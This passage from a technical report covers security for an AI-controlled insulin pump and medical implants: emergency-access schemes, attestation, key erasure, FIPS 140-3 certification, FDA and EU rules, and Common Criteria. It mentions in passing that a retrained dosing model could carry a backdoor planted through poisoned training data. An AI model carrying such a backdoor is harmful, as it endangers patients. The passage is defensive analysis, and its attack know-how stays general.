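Denning and colleagues propose a "cloaker", a device that the patient wears like a bracelet. While the patient wears it, the implant ignores every programmer that the cloaker hasn't approved. When someone removes it, the implant accepts all programmers. A cloaker that is lost, broken or out of battery therefore can't lock out an emergency team. A pulse sensor could ensure that a cloaker forgotten in a bag doesn't count as worn.

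However, an attacker can make a cloaker seem absent by jamming its radio signal. Denning and colleagues suggest sending the messages at unpredictable times and alerting the patient when the cloaker detects jamming. They had earlier recommended that implants sound an alert whenever they communicate, but they note that the alert can't stop an attack and that the patient may be incapacitated moments later. Patients who dislike the bracelet and leave it at home have no protection. Denning and colleagues said that cloakers weren't ready for use.

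Physical closeness is the simplest test. Some pacemakers switch to a fixed rate when someone holds a magnet over them, which takes seconds and needs no password or network. But closeness doesn't prove authority. Attackers have often extended the range of short-range radio, and they can hide equipment where people pass close by, such as at a subway turnstile. Measuring a signal's travel time can stop long-range relays but not the hidden equipment.

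James and colleagues conclude that no mechanism can maximise security, safety and accountability together, and that each one shifts risk from one group to another. They call for a maximum permitted access time and a log of every override. They rely on reasoning and on research into other medical technology because few studies have examined how emergency staff use implants. Their argument would be more convincing with measured delays for each mechanism.

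The trade-off also seems less severe if emergency access covers only a few actions, as it does with the magnet. An implant could let anyone at very close range suspend shocks or start a fixed programme, but require a valid credential for everything else. An attacker could still suspend shocks, which might kill a patient who needs one, so emergency access should end when the magnet moves away.

### When remote attestation fails

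A failed attestation check resembles a tamper alarm, but the hospital has to distinguish a bad result from a missing one. A bad result is a fresh, validly signed report that lists software the manufacturer never approved. A reply with an invalid signature counts as missing, because anyone on the network can send one while posing as the device.

A missing attestation report should never stop treatment. If it did, an attacker could stop the example pump by jamming its radio, much as jamming could open an implant that relies on a cloaker to outside access. The hospital could withhold new settings until a report arrives, but the pump's dosing shouldn't change.

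A bad attestation result justifies a stronger response. The hospital should block remote changes immediately, and the manufacturer should check whether its list of approved hashes is out of date. If the software is unknown, the server can send the motor controller a signed request to start the basic programme, and the pump can sound an alarm and give the reason. The server shouldn't be able to order an erasure or a shutdown. With one false failure per 10,000 reports, as before, 100,000 pumps reporting daily would produce 3,650 false alarms a year, about four times as many as the tamper sensors.

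An attacker who stole a server key could also use the request to switch every pump to its basic programme at once. The manufacturer could limit the damage by requiring a second person to approve any requests beyond, say, the first 50 each day.

### Which keys to erase, and what should keep working

The functions that keep a patient alive should not depend on any secret that the device might erase. Checking a signature requires only a public key, so the motor controller can still verify its limits and basic programme after the secure element has erased every secret. The proposal below separates these functions from the erasable secrets.

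| Item in the example pump | After strong evidence of tampering | On resale or disposal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping key for history, Wi-Fi credentials and phone pairing | Erase | Erase |
| Key that authenticates dose commands to the motor controller | Erase | Erase |
| Device key for logs and attestation | Erase | Erase last, after the final report |
| Motor controller's own log key | Keep, but the server marks its records as doubtful | Erase |
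| Public keys of the manufacturer and clinic | Keep | Keep the manufacturer's |
| Dose limits | Keep | Keep |
| Patient's basic programme and recent dose record | Keep | Erase |

Erasing the dose-command key disconnects the AI without any further decision by software. The main processor can still propose doses, but it can no longer get a valid MAC for them, so the motor controller rejects them and runs the basic programme.

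The record of recent doses has to survive because losing it would reset the hourly limit, so the pump shouldn't encrypt it under the wrapping key. According to ZeroRISC, FIPS 140-3 extends zeroisation to public keys, so the certified part of the pump may also have to erase more than this table shows. The public keys that the motor controller needs should therefore be stored outside that part.

The pump should respond less severely to weak evidence of tampering, such as a single trigger from one sensor. It can sound an alarm, block remote changes and keep all its keys while the user checks the case. If the pump has erased its keys, a clinic can inspect it and load new keys, or replace the pump.

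An implant should keep the key that protects its treatment settings even after a tamper alarm, because it can't easily get a new one. It can erase the keys for home monitoring and stored medical history. It should also keep a public key for checking hospital programmers. A programmer would then prove its identity by signing a fresh nonce from the implant, which works even if the implant has lost every secret. Certificates that expire after a few months would limit how long a programmer sold on eBay could be used. An emergency team without a valid certificate can still use the magnet.

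## What does a FIPS 140-3 certificate establish?

The maker of the example pump can't easily check a data sheet's claim that a secure element keeps its keys secret and resists tampering. FIPS 140-3 is the standard that the US and Canadian governments use to check such claims. A certificate means that an accredited laboratory tested one exact version of a product and government reviewers accepted the laboratory's report. It covers only the cryptographic part, so fitting a certified chip doesn't make the pump certified.

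FIPS 140-3 itself contains few technical requirements. It takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790 and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*. NIST adjusts both through its own publications and interprets them in implementation guidance, which it revises several times a year.

### The module and its boundary

FIPS 140-3 applies to a cryptographic module, meaning the hardware, software or firmware inside a boundary. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the newest edition of ISO/IEC 19790, describes this boundary as an explicitly defined perimeter around all the module's components. The vendor decides where to draw the boundary, which can enclose a whole server, a single chip, or a program that runs on someone else's computer.

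It can also enclose part of a chip, which NIST calls a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem. The security block in an implant's processor could therefore have its own certificate, even if the rest of the processor has none. Since February 2026, NIST has allowed several such subsystems to share a certificate if they meet certain conditions, according to its log of changes to the implementation guidance, *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026).

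A small cryptographic boundary around the secure element alone suits a pump maker best, because the maker can then update everything else without affecting the certificate. If the boundary enclosed the main processor, it would also include the dosing model, and a laboratory would at least have to assess each new version of the model before the certificate covered it.

### Eleven areas and four levels

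The laboratory examines the module in eleven areas. For a secure element, they come down to the following.

| Area | What the laboratory examines |
|---|---|
| Module specification | The boundary, the version numbers and the approved algorithms |
| Interfaces | Every path by which commands, data and status enter or leave |
| Roles, services and authentication | Who may use each function, and how the chip recognises them |
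| Software and firmware security | How the chip checks its own code for changes |
| Operational environment | The operating system, mainly where users can modify it |
| Physical security | Coatings, covers, seals, and behaviour in extreme heat, cold or voltage |
| Non-invasive security | Protection against side-channel attacks |
| Sensitive security parameter management | How the chip creates, stores and erases keys |
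| Self-tests | Whether the chip tests its algorithms and stops if a test fails |
| Life-cycle assurance | Design records, the vendor's own testing, delivery and instructions |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Any further defences that the vendor claims |

Each area has up to four levels, and the overall level is the lowest that the module reaches in any applicable area. ISO/IEC point out that the cryptography is the same at every level, so a Level 4 chip doesn't encrypt more strongly than a Level 1 program. Higher levels add physical protection and evidence of careful design. The stricter requirements in a table by the test laboratory atsec (2019) include low-level testing by the vendor and design documents that state what must be true before and after each component runs.

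ISO/IEC 19790 leaves the choice of security level to the organisation that uses the module. It mentions "life protecting data" among the things a module might guard, but it doesn't specify a level for an insulin pump.

### Physical protection and erasure at each level

The table gives the main rules in the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, on which FIPS 140-3 is based.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
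|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Production-grade parts | An opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | A hard coating or strong enclosure; opening a cover or door triggers erasure | For a single chip, a coating that resists prying and solvents; for several chips, an envelope that detects intrusion and triggers erasure; protection against fault injection for both |
| Extreme temperature and voltage | No requirement | No requirement | Either testing or protective circuits | Protective circuits |
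| Non-invasive attacks | Documentation of any defences | The same | Defences that pass approved tests | Defences that pass stricter approved tests |
| Zeroisation | The operator may do it, for example by destroying the module | The module does it and signals completion | The same | Immediate and impossible to interrupt; includes encrypted secrets |

At Level 4, FIPS 140-3 requires only modules made of several chips to have a mesh that senses drilling and erases the keys. A single chip can meet Level 4 with a coating so hard to remove that prying it off or dissolving it will probably destroy the chip. A Level 4 rating for physical security therefore doesn't establish that a secure element has a mesh.

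Levels 3 and 4 also have different rules for temperature and voltage. At Level 3, the vendor can choose either environmental failure testing, in which the laboratory takes the module outside its normal range and checks that any failure leaves its secrets safe, or environmental failure protection, which uses circuits that monitor temperature and voltage and shut the module down or erase its secrets when either goes out of range. Level 4 requires environmental failure protection.

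Whether a secure element shuts down or erases its keys matters a lot to a patient. If a pump gets too hot in a parked car, a secure element that shuts down can work again once it cools, but one that erases its keys leaves the pump on its basic programme until a clinic loads new keys. The module's Security Policy, a public document that accompanies the certificate, should give the temperature and voltage limits and the response at each. A pump maker should read that part before choosing a chip.

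On 20 November 2026, NIST added a section called "Environmental Testing" to its implementation guidance for these rules. A chip supplier preparing a submission should ask its laboratory how the new guidance affects the temperature and voltage tests. NIST also recently changed its guidance on the physical noise sources used to generate random numbers. Until the end of 2026, it strongly recommends that vendors evaluate these sources under several operating conditions, and after that it requires them to. This matters for ECDSA because a random number generator that becomes predictable in the cold could expose the number k, and with it the private key.

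### What the physical tests involve

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) suggests tools for the physical tests, including craft knives, a rotary tool, dentist's picks, a hammer, chisels, a heat gun, spray coolant, an oscilloscope, a variable power supply and a temperature chamber. With these, a tester can check whether someone at a workbench could get through a coating without leaving damage. The suggested tools don't include the lasers and focused ion beams that specialists use to attack the circuits themselves.

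A tester also tries to lift tamper-evident seals and put them back without leaving a trace. At Level 3 and above, each seal needs its own number or another distinguishing mark, because an attacker could otherwise replace it with an identical one. For the example pump, the mark helps only if the clinic has a record of it.

At Level 1, a supplier can meet the zeroisation rules by instructing the hospital to crush the chip before disposal, but from Level 2 the chip has to erase the secrets itself and signal when it has finished. In September 2025, NIST removed a passage about manual procedures from its guidance on this signal because such procedures apply only at Level 1.

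NIST has also tightened its definition of memory that can't change after manufacture, such as a boot ROM or one-time-programmable fuses. A module doesn't have to check code in such memory for changes. Since April 2026, the definition has depended on whether the memory technology can be programmed only once, and the vendor has to provide evidence of this. NIST replaced a ten-year period in the rule with the certificate's sunset date. If a device stays in use after its chip's certificate reaches that date, it therefore needs separate evidence that the memory will last.

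### Side-channel attacks lack an official test

FIPS 140-3 has an area for side-channel (non-invasive) attacks, but NIST appears not to have approved any test metrics for it. The publication meant to contain them came out in March 2020, and NIST proposed a revision in August 2021. The revision was still a draft when NIST last updated its list of standards, in November 2025. None of the guidance changes that NIST logged from July 2023 to 20 November 2026 cover non-invasive testing.

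Without approved metrics, a laboratory has no official pass mark for a chip's leakage. The vendor can still describe its side-channel defences under "mitigation of other attacks". atsec summarises this area as covering attacks that currently have no testable requirements, except at the strictest level. A FIPS 140-3 certificate is therefore weak evidence that a chip resists power analysis, and that resistance is one of the main reasons for buying a secure element. Stronger evidence has to come from other certification schemes or from the maker's own tests.

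### Who tests the module and who decides

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have run jointly since 1995, makes the final decision. A submission goes through these steps:

1. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and supplies the module and its design documents.
2. The laboratory works through a list of assertions, statements that must be true at the level the vendor wants. For each, the vendor provides specified evidence and the laboratory carries out specified tests.
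3. Separate programmes check the algorithms against known answers and assess the source of random numbers.
4. The laboratory sends its report to CMVP and pays a fee. Reviewers read the report and send back comments, which the laboratory answers after consulting the vendor.
5. When the reviewers have no more comments, NIST publishes the certificate.

A FIPS 140-3 certificate shows that a laboratory has confirmed that the module does what the standard requires. The laboratory has less freedom than an attacker to look for weaknesses that the standard doesn't cover, and ISO/IEC warn that conformity isn't enough to ensure that a module is secure.

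The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. CMVP counters this with penalty points. According to NIST, a laboratory can receive five points if a security flaw turns up in a module it submitted, or if it deliberately misrepresents the module. If it collects twelve points within two years, CMVP recommends suspending its accreditation. The penalties deter leniency, but they apply only when somebody discovers the problem.

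### Certificate 5139, line by line

NXP's SE052F is a secure element that a pump maker could buy today. NIST's *Certificate #5139* contains these main entries:

| Line | Entry | What it means for a pump maker |
|---|---|---|
| Module | SE052F, hardware, single chip | The certificate covers the chip alone |
| Standard and status | FIPS 140-3, active | NIST has neither retired nor revoked it |
| Overall level | 3 | Every applicable area reaches at least Level 3 |
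| Exceptions | Physical security at Level 4; operational environment not applicable | The package exceeds the overall level |
| Caveat | Valid when installed, initialised and configured as Section 11 of the Security Policy specifies | The maker's factory has work to do |
| Hardware | N7122 A1 | Another revision doesn't count |
| Firmware | Exact platform, ROM and patch identifiers; IoT applet 7.2.22; SEMS Lite applet 2.0.2.11 | Another version doesn't count |
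| First validation | 16 January 2026, laboratory Acumen Security | |
| Sunset date | 10 March 2029 | The certificate then becomes historical |

A chip straight from the supplier isn't yet configured as the certificate describes. If the factory skips a configuration step, it could ship thousands of pumps whose chips have the right part number but don't meet the certificate's conditions. Leaving NXP's default channel keys in place is an obvious risk. NIST issued guidance in September 2025 on who has to replace default authentication data. The pump maker should keep a production record showing that each chip received its final configuration.

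The certificate is just as specific about firmware. The patch identifier is sixteen zeros, which presumably means the laboratory tested the chip without a patch. SEMS Lite is NXP's system for updating the chip's applets after it leaves the factory. An update to the IoT applet would therefore produce a chip that the certificate doesn't list, unless NIST has added the new version by then.

The algorithms include AES, ECDSA, RSA and several hash functions, but none of the post-quantum signatures described earlier. This is a limit of the chip as validated, not of the programme, since NIST added self-test requirements for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in August 2024. The example pump can still use post-quantum signatures for its software, because the main processor checks those. The chip itself would sign dose records with ECDSA or RSA, which NIST plans to disallow after 2035.

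The list also contains SHA-1, a hash function that is no longer safe for new signatures, and curves outside NIST's recommendations with strengths as low as 112 bits. The certificate shows what the chip can do, but it doesn't prevent a pump maker from choosing a weaker option.

The certificate lasts a little over three years, although five is usual. In the earlier example of a device that goes on sale in 2029 and needs support until 2044, NIST would retire the certificate in the device's first year on the market unless NXP renewed it. If the pump maker obtained its own certificate for a larger module with the SE052F inside, that certificate could become historical too, because NIST can retire a validation that depends on a retired one.

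### What the pump maker can claim

With the right versions and configuration, the maker could accurately write: "This pump contains an NXP SE052F secure element, validated to FIPS 140-3 at overall Level 3, certificate #5139." The certificate number lets a hospital look up the current status. The maker could add that the chip's physical security is at Level 4.

Several shorter claims would be false or misleading:

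- "FIPS 140-3 validated insulin pump" is false, because no laboratory tested the pump.
- "Level 4 security" turns the rating for one area into a rating for the whole chip.
- "FIPS-validated dosing" suggests that somebody checked the doses.
- "Certified against side-channel attacks" claims a test for which NIST appears to have no approved metrics.

US federal buyers may ask for more than a validated chip. In its manual, NIST treats data protected with unvalidated cryptography as "unprotected plaintext". The rule applies to federal agencies, so it would cover a veterans' hospital but not a private one. If the example pump's main processor encrypts its radio traffic with an unvalidated library, the veterans' hospital has to treat that traffic as unencrypted, however good the secure element is. The maker could move the encryption into the secure element or use a validated software library on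 the main processor. The library would have its own certificate, level and sunset date.

### What lies outside the boundary

Most of what keeps the patient safe lies outside the SE052F's boundary, including the dosing model, the table of limits, the motor controller, and the main processor with its copies of the channel keys. If malware uses the chip to sign a false dose record, the chip still complies with its certificate.

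The hospital's or manufacturer's attestation verifier is also outside the module's boundary under the attestation definitions in the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. The standard defines the attestation record as containing measurements of software, firmware or hardware within the cryptographic module. For a secure element, that means the chip's own firmware and settings. Such a validated attestation service could show that the SE052F was genuine and unaltered, but not which dosing model the pump was running.

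A validated chip can also give the pump a new way to fail. A module has to stop its cryptographic work when a critical self-test fails, so that it doesn't produce signatures with a faulty circuit. In the example pump, the motor controller would then receive no valid dose commands, just as if the chip had erased its keys. FIPS laboratories don't test whether the patient still gets insulin, so the pump maker has to do so by forcing the chip into its error state and checking that the motor controller starts the basic programme.

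### FIPS 140-2 certificates after September 2026

Many devices in use contain modules validated under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. CMVP stopped accepting new modules under that standard in April 2022, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 22 September 2026 as the date for moving all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to the historical list.

NIST lets each agency decide whether to keep using a module with a historical certificate, based on how and where the agency uses it. Some people in the industry call these certificates expired, which makes their status sound worse than it is. Nobody may cite a revoked certificate as evidence of compliance. NIST can revoke a certificate because of a security flaw or false information, while a certificate can become historical through age alone.

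A hospital doesn't have to remove a pump just because its chip's FIPS 140-2 certificate became historical in September. The chip works as it did before, and NIST supports buying and using such modules for existing systems. The change in status is still a reason to check why NIST retired the certificate, since the cause may also be an algorithm that is no longer approved. A manufacturer designing a new pump for federal buyers should start with a FIPS 140-3 module.

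### How long validation takes

The CMVP validation queue seems to be moving much faster than it did in 2025. In a presentation from a test laboratory, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process that September, with an estimated 15 people handling them. CMVP had issued seven validations in August and September. At that pace, clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows the delay for one module, an Intel network component that joined the Modules in Process (MIP) list by June 2025. The module waited at least 250 days for a reviewer, then took 91 days to reach the final stage, including about 40 with the laboratory.

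By 30 November 2026, the list had fallen to 181 modules, according to NIST (2026). It names 172 of them, and only 13 of those were awaiting review. Nine had reached that stage since 28 October, and the other four had been there since 2025. All four come from companies in the SK hynix group. NIST doesn't start a review until the laboratory has paid, so their delay may be unrelated to a shortage of reviewers.

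Another 69 modules were in review, about half of them for five weeks or less and the longest since 30 July. CMVP was waiting for laboratories to answer comments on 52 more, 12 of which had been at that stage since early July or earlier. A slow vendor or laboratory can now cause at least as much delay as the government. NIST puts a submission on hold after 90 days without an answer and normally drops it after 180.

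NIST gives no average waiting time. If a reviewer starts within about a month and the rest goes as it did for the Intel component, a clean submission might take roughly four months. Laboratory testing comes before submission and can take longer. None of the 172 modules is a medical device, as one would expect if manufacturers buy validated chips and libraries and leave validation to the suppliers.

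### The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790

ISO and IEC published a new edition of the requirements in February 2025, but it doesn't appear to apply to FIPS 140-3 yet. In November 2025, NIST still listed the 2012 edition, with its 2015 corrections, and no guidance change logged since then mentions a move to the 2025 edition. A supplier that advertises a chip as meeting ISO/IEC 19790:2025 is therefore describing different requirements from those behind a current FIPS 140-3 certificate.

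The 2025 edition keeps the eleven areas and four levels. The most useful change for a medical device maker is that the annex on non-invasive attacks now incorporates ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for testing resistance to them. If NIST adopted that annex, laboratories would have a common test for side-channel leakage. But NIST could replace the annex with its own rules, as it can for several others, so adopting the new edition wouldn't guarantee a common test. The edition also adds an annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation.

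### Does validation delay security fixes?

Critics argue that the programme discourages vendors from fixing their products. Corsec's *Designing for FIPS 140-3* warns that engineers may delay critical patches to keep an existing certificate, which leaves systems open to known attacks. Corsec sells help with validation, so it has an interest in making the process sound difficult, but the problem follows from the rules, because a certificate lists exact firmware versions and a fix creates a version that isn't on it. A federal hospital may then have to choose between a certified chip with a known flaw and a corrected chip whose cryptography officially counts as no protection.

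The programme has several ways to reduce the delay, which NIST sets out in its manual:

- Only new modules and updates that change less than 30% of the security features go through the main queue. Smaller changes have separate queues, which NIST expects to move faster.
- Fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities have their own type of submission.
- A vendor can correct a module that is still waiting for review without losing its place.
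- If a vendor reports a problem and proposes a date for the correction, CMVP can keep the certificate active in the meantime.
- Once it has validated the fix, CMVP can remove the vulnerable version from the certificate.

These measures answer much of the criticism, particularly the last measure, which stops the certificate from favouring the flawed version indefinitely. But people outside the programme can't easily tell how well they work, because NIST's public list of modules in process includes only submissions that lead to a new certificate and so omits many smaller updates. The list therefore can't show whether a fix typically takes two weeks to approve, which would be a minor inconvenience, or six months, which would support the critics.

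For the example pump, the small boundary removes most of the problem. The radio software, operating system and dosing application are all outside the SE052F, so the maker can fix them as soon as a fix is ready. A flaw in the chip's own firmware is harder to handle. If it puts patients at risk, the maker should install the correction as soon as testing shows that it is safe, and tell hospitals that the chip no longer matches its certificate. To keep the period without a matching certificate short, a supply contract could require the chip vendor to submit security fixes for validation within a fixed number of days.

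## What do medical device regulators and other certification schemes require?

The maker of the example pump doesn't need a FIPS 140-3 certificate to sell it in the United States, but does need to satisfy FDA. Most of what FDA has written about security hardware is advice, and the binding part is short and doesn't mention chips.

### What US law requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to any "cyber device". That means a medical device that contains software its maker installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that an attacker might exploit. Anyone who asks FDA for permission to sell such a device must:

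- submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- run processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- issue patches, on a regular cycle for ordinary known vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones
- supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components

Under FDA's broad interpretation, a device "can connect to the internet" if it has a USB port, a Bluetooth radio or the magnetic link used between an implant and its programmer, even if the maker didn't intend it to go online. The example pump clearly qualifies, and so does almost any implant that a clinician can reprogram. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) reported that the section would join FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist on 1 October 2023. FDA can use that checklist to turn away an incomplete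 submission before reviewing it.

Section 524B doesn't specify where manufacturers must store keys or how they must verify signatures. The government may add requirements by regulation, but FDA notes that this is optional.

If a flaw in the secure element's firmware could put patients at uncontrolled risk, the law requires a patch as soon as possible, even though the patched chip may no longer match its FIPS certificate. The same law makes it a prohibited act to fail to meet the duties on secure processes and patches.

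FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, is also binding. It incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, so manufacturers must manage risks and validate their software. It too leaves the choice of hardware to them.

### What FDA recommends about hardware

FDA's cybersecurity guidance of 3 February 2026 is much more specific, but it is not binding.

| Subject | FDA's recommendation | In the example pump |
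|---|---|---|
| Security hardware | Consider it, and use it when possible, to authenticate messages and check code | A secure element would fit, and so might an on-chip security block |
| Cryptography | Current NIST-recommended standards, such as FIPS 140-3, or equally strong protection | No certificate needed |
| Keys | Full compromise of one device must not reveal the keys of others | No master key in the pump, and no key derived only from its serial number |
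| Physical access | Tamper-evident seals on the case and sensitive ports; test ports disabled or restricted | Seals on the case and service port |
| Old versions | No downgrades unless safety makes them absolutely necessary, and a log entry for each | Version counters, with old weights reissued under a new number |
| Running code | Industry best practice for checking integrity during execution | The maker chooses the method |
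| Failed authentication | Consider how the device should respond | The maker chooses the response |

The guidance mentions hardware-backed TEEs as one example of how to contain an attack that has partly succeeded, but it doesn't call for a secure element or remote attestation, and it never mentions a hardware root of trust. A maker that used only software protection would have to explain why hardware wasn't possible, which would be difficult for an insulin pump because suitable chips are already on sale.

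FDA's recommendation on cryptography may affect the choice of chip more than its recommendation on hardware. FDA recommends protection that stays strong for the device's whole service life. A maker would therefore struggle to justify a secure element that could sign only with ECDSA or RSA, which NIST plans to disallow after 2035.

Against physical attacks, the guidance recommends seals but not a mesh, and it doesn't recommend that devices erase their keys when someone opens the case. This seems sensible because many tamper alarms would be false. FDA also suggests that the labelling explain how to erase sensitive data before disposal. Such instructions would have helped the hospitals whose Wi-Fi passwords were found on used devices sold on eBay.

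FDA's advice on running code is weaker. It says a well-secured system can verify the integrity of software while it runs, which secure boot alone can't do. But its example is host-based intrusion detection, a program on the device that watches for suspicious activity. An attacker who controlled the pump's main processor could probably switch that program off. A hardware monitor such as RATA or ACFA would be harder to disable.

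FDA devotes only one line to how a device should respond when authentication fails. Elsewhere it advises makers to weigh benefits against risks before letting a security event interrupt normal operation, and to specify how well each part works after losing communication. The example pump's basic programme is compatible with this advice, but a maker could also follow the advice and choose a worse response.

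The guidance comes closest to addressing dose limits when it recommends checking that incoming values fall within safe ranges and protecting critical settings such as energy output. It also recommends requiring a deliberate physical action, such as pressing a switch, for operations where an unauthenticated command could cause harm. It doesn't say the limit should be enforced on a separate processor, so a check inside the dosing application would satisfy the wording, even though malware could remove that check.

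### How much force the advice has

A maker may use methods other than those FDA recommends, but it still has to convince FDA that the device is safe and effective. In one FDA example, a maker submits a 510(k) application for nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. The 510(k) route requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA would probably reject the application if the maker's further test data were inadequate.

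FDA also recommends that the maker's threat model assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. A separate analysis should cover attacks that could harm many patients at once, which would reveal the danger of a shared key or of a server command that could shut down every pump. FDA also recommends that makers describe any built-in features that are switched off, as Medtronic's dormant stimulation mode was, and provide assurance that nobody can misuse them.

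FDA's approach and FIPS 140-3 differ mainly in who does the testing. FDA recommends penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the device. The testers may work for the manufacturer, but FDA wants to know how independent they are. An accredited laboratory must test a FIPS module, but against a narrower list of requirements.

FDA recommends less documentation for clinical trials. The consent form should describe cybersecurity risks, but penetration test results, for example, are optional. Volunteers who try a new neural-network controller may therefore use a pump that has had less security testing than one on sale.

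### A new algorithm in the same architecture

When a maker has to submit a modified device, FDA bases the amount of security paperwork on the kind of change. Changes to encryption, connectivity or the update process call for the full set. A change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone is "unlikely to impact cybersecurity", and the maker can send much less:

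- a reference to its earlier vulnerability plan, with any changes
- a statement about critical vulnerabilities, including any it has fixed since the last authorisation
- a software bill of materials

This makes sense for a retrained dosing model. New weights don't open a network port or weaken a signature, and FDA still reviews whether the doses are safe. Repeating the whole security review would also delay useful improvements.

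But a new model can introduce a security problem, such as a backdoor planted through the training data, without any change to the architecture. The hourly limit might also have suited the old model's typical errors but not the new one's. FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the change, but that doesn't cover problems nobody has discovered.

The word "architecture" could also cause confusion, because machine-learning engineers use it for the arrangement of layers in a neural network, while FDA appears to mean the structure of the device's software and connections. A pump maker that replaced a small neural network with a much larger one would be wise to ask FDA which documents it expects. For any new model, the maker could include evidence about the source of the training data and a new test of the dose limits, even if the shorter list doesn't include them.

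### Updates that FDA approves in advance

For AI-enabled devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a change control plan, such as the iLet pump's, describe the changes the maker wants to make without new submissions, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. For devices with full premarket approval, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes the condition that the device must remain safe and effective.

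The preceding version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), shows the limits of such a plan with a hypothetical example of software that detects when intensive care patients become unstable. The maker retrains the software as planned, and the change needs no new submission because the software gives fewer false alarms while remaining sensitive enough. In a variation, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Because the plan didn't include that ability, the maker needs a new submission before advertising it.

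For the example pump, a plan could cover retraining the model to cause fewer episodes of low glucose. If the new model also let patients stop announcing meals, the maker would probably need a new submission unless the plan had covered that use. The same would apply to raising the hourly limit from 3 units to 4.

FDA was also willing to consider automatic updates and models that differ between hospitals or patients. It suggested limits on automatic changes, much like the signed range for the pump's adapted values. Using different models at different hospitals would complicate remote attestation, because the verifier would need the expected hash for each hospital.

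If the maker departs from an authorised plan, the device can become "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that the maker may not sell. Secure boot can help the maker keep to the plan if the release system signs a model only after it has passed every test in the plan. The manifest could also record the plan's version. The pump can't confirm that the tests took place, so it still relies on the people who sign.

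Other questions in the 2024 document are what stops anyone from secretly adding or deleting training data, how the manufacturer will verify that alarms work after an update, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. The cybersecurity guidance discourages downgrades, but a manufacturer can restore an earlier version and still follow the guidance if it signs a new authorisation for the old model, as FDA suggests for exceptional cases, or reissues the old weights under a higher version number.

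FDA intends to finalise its guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In August, FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, but the paper creates no duties.

### The European rules

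The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and to protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop them working properly. Like section 524B, it doesn't prescribe a chip. It puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, the highest risk class, so the example pump can't go on sale until a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a government) has assessed it.

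That assessment also brings the pump under the AI Act, which treats an AI system as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that a notified body must assess. The Act requires event logs, human oversight, and protection against attacks such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. It excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a simple threshold-based stimulator may fall outside it.

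The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the Medical Device Regulation. A maker should plan for the 2027 date unless it has confirmed that a later date has become law.

The Cyber Resilience Act has the most detailed European rules on the security of connected products, but it exempts devices that the Medical Device Regulation covers. The exemption applies to the finished pump, but a secure element sold as a separate product is still subject to the Act, which lists secure elements among its "critical" products. Chip vendors have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A pump maker will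 therefore probably learn more about security flaws from its chip supplier.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the usual scheme for testing whether a secure element can withstand a skilled attacker. The vendor first writes a security target, which defines the product under test, the threats it should resist, the conditions it assumes and the protections it claims. A laboratory evaluates the product against those claims, and a national authority certifies the result. The vendor can also adopt a protection profile, a set of requirements that many similar products share, which makes certificates easier to compare.

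The evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design, the development process and the tests. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean stronger protection, because a product could reach a high level for a short list of easy claims. A buyer therefore has to read the security target as well as the level on the certificate.

A separate grade covers resistance to attack. The laboratory looks for ways to break the product and scores the effort that each would take. In the general method, a lower total means an easier attack. Here is an invented attack that extracts a key from a pump:

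| Factor | What the attacker needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month | 4 |
| Skill | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Documents that the vendor shares only under agreement | 3 |
| Access | Unlimited, because the attacker owns the pump | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised laboratory tools | 4 |
| Total | | 17 |

A product with this weakness could still pass the test for "enhanced-basic" attackers, which allows no successful attack rated below 14 points. It would fail the tests for "moderate" and "high" attackers, where the thresholds are 20 and 25 points.

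For smart cards and similar chips, laboratories use a different table that scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. The separate scores matter most for pumps that share a key, because only the first extraction is hard.

Common Criteria also covers side channels, where FIPS 140-3 has a gap. For the highest chip grade, the laboratory tries power analysis and fault injection on the chip. If a thief could examine a pump at leisure, a Common Criteria certificate at that grade is better evidence of physical resistance than a FIPS certificate, though the FIPS certificate remains better evidence that the chip implements approved algorithms correctly.

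### Lighter schemes for connected devices

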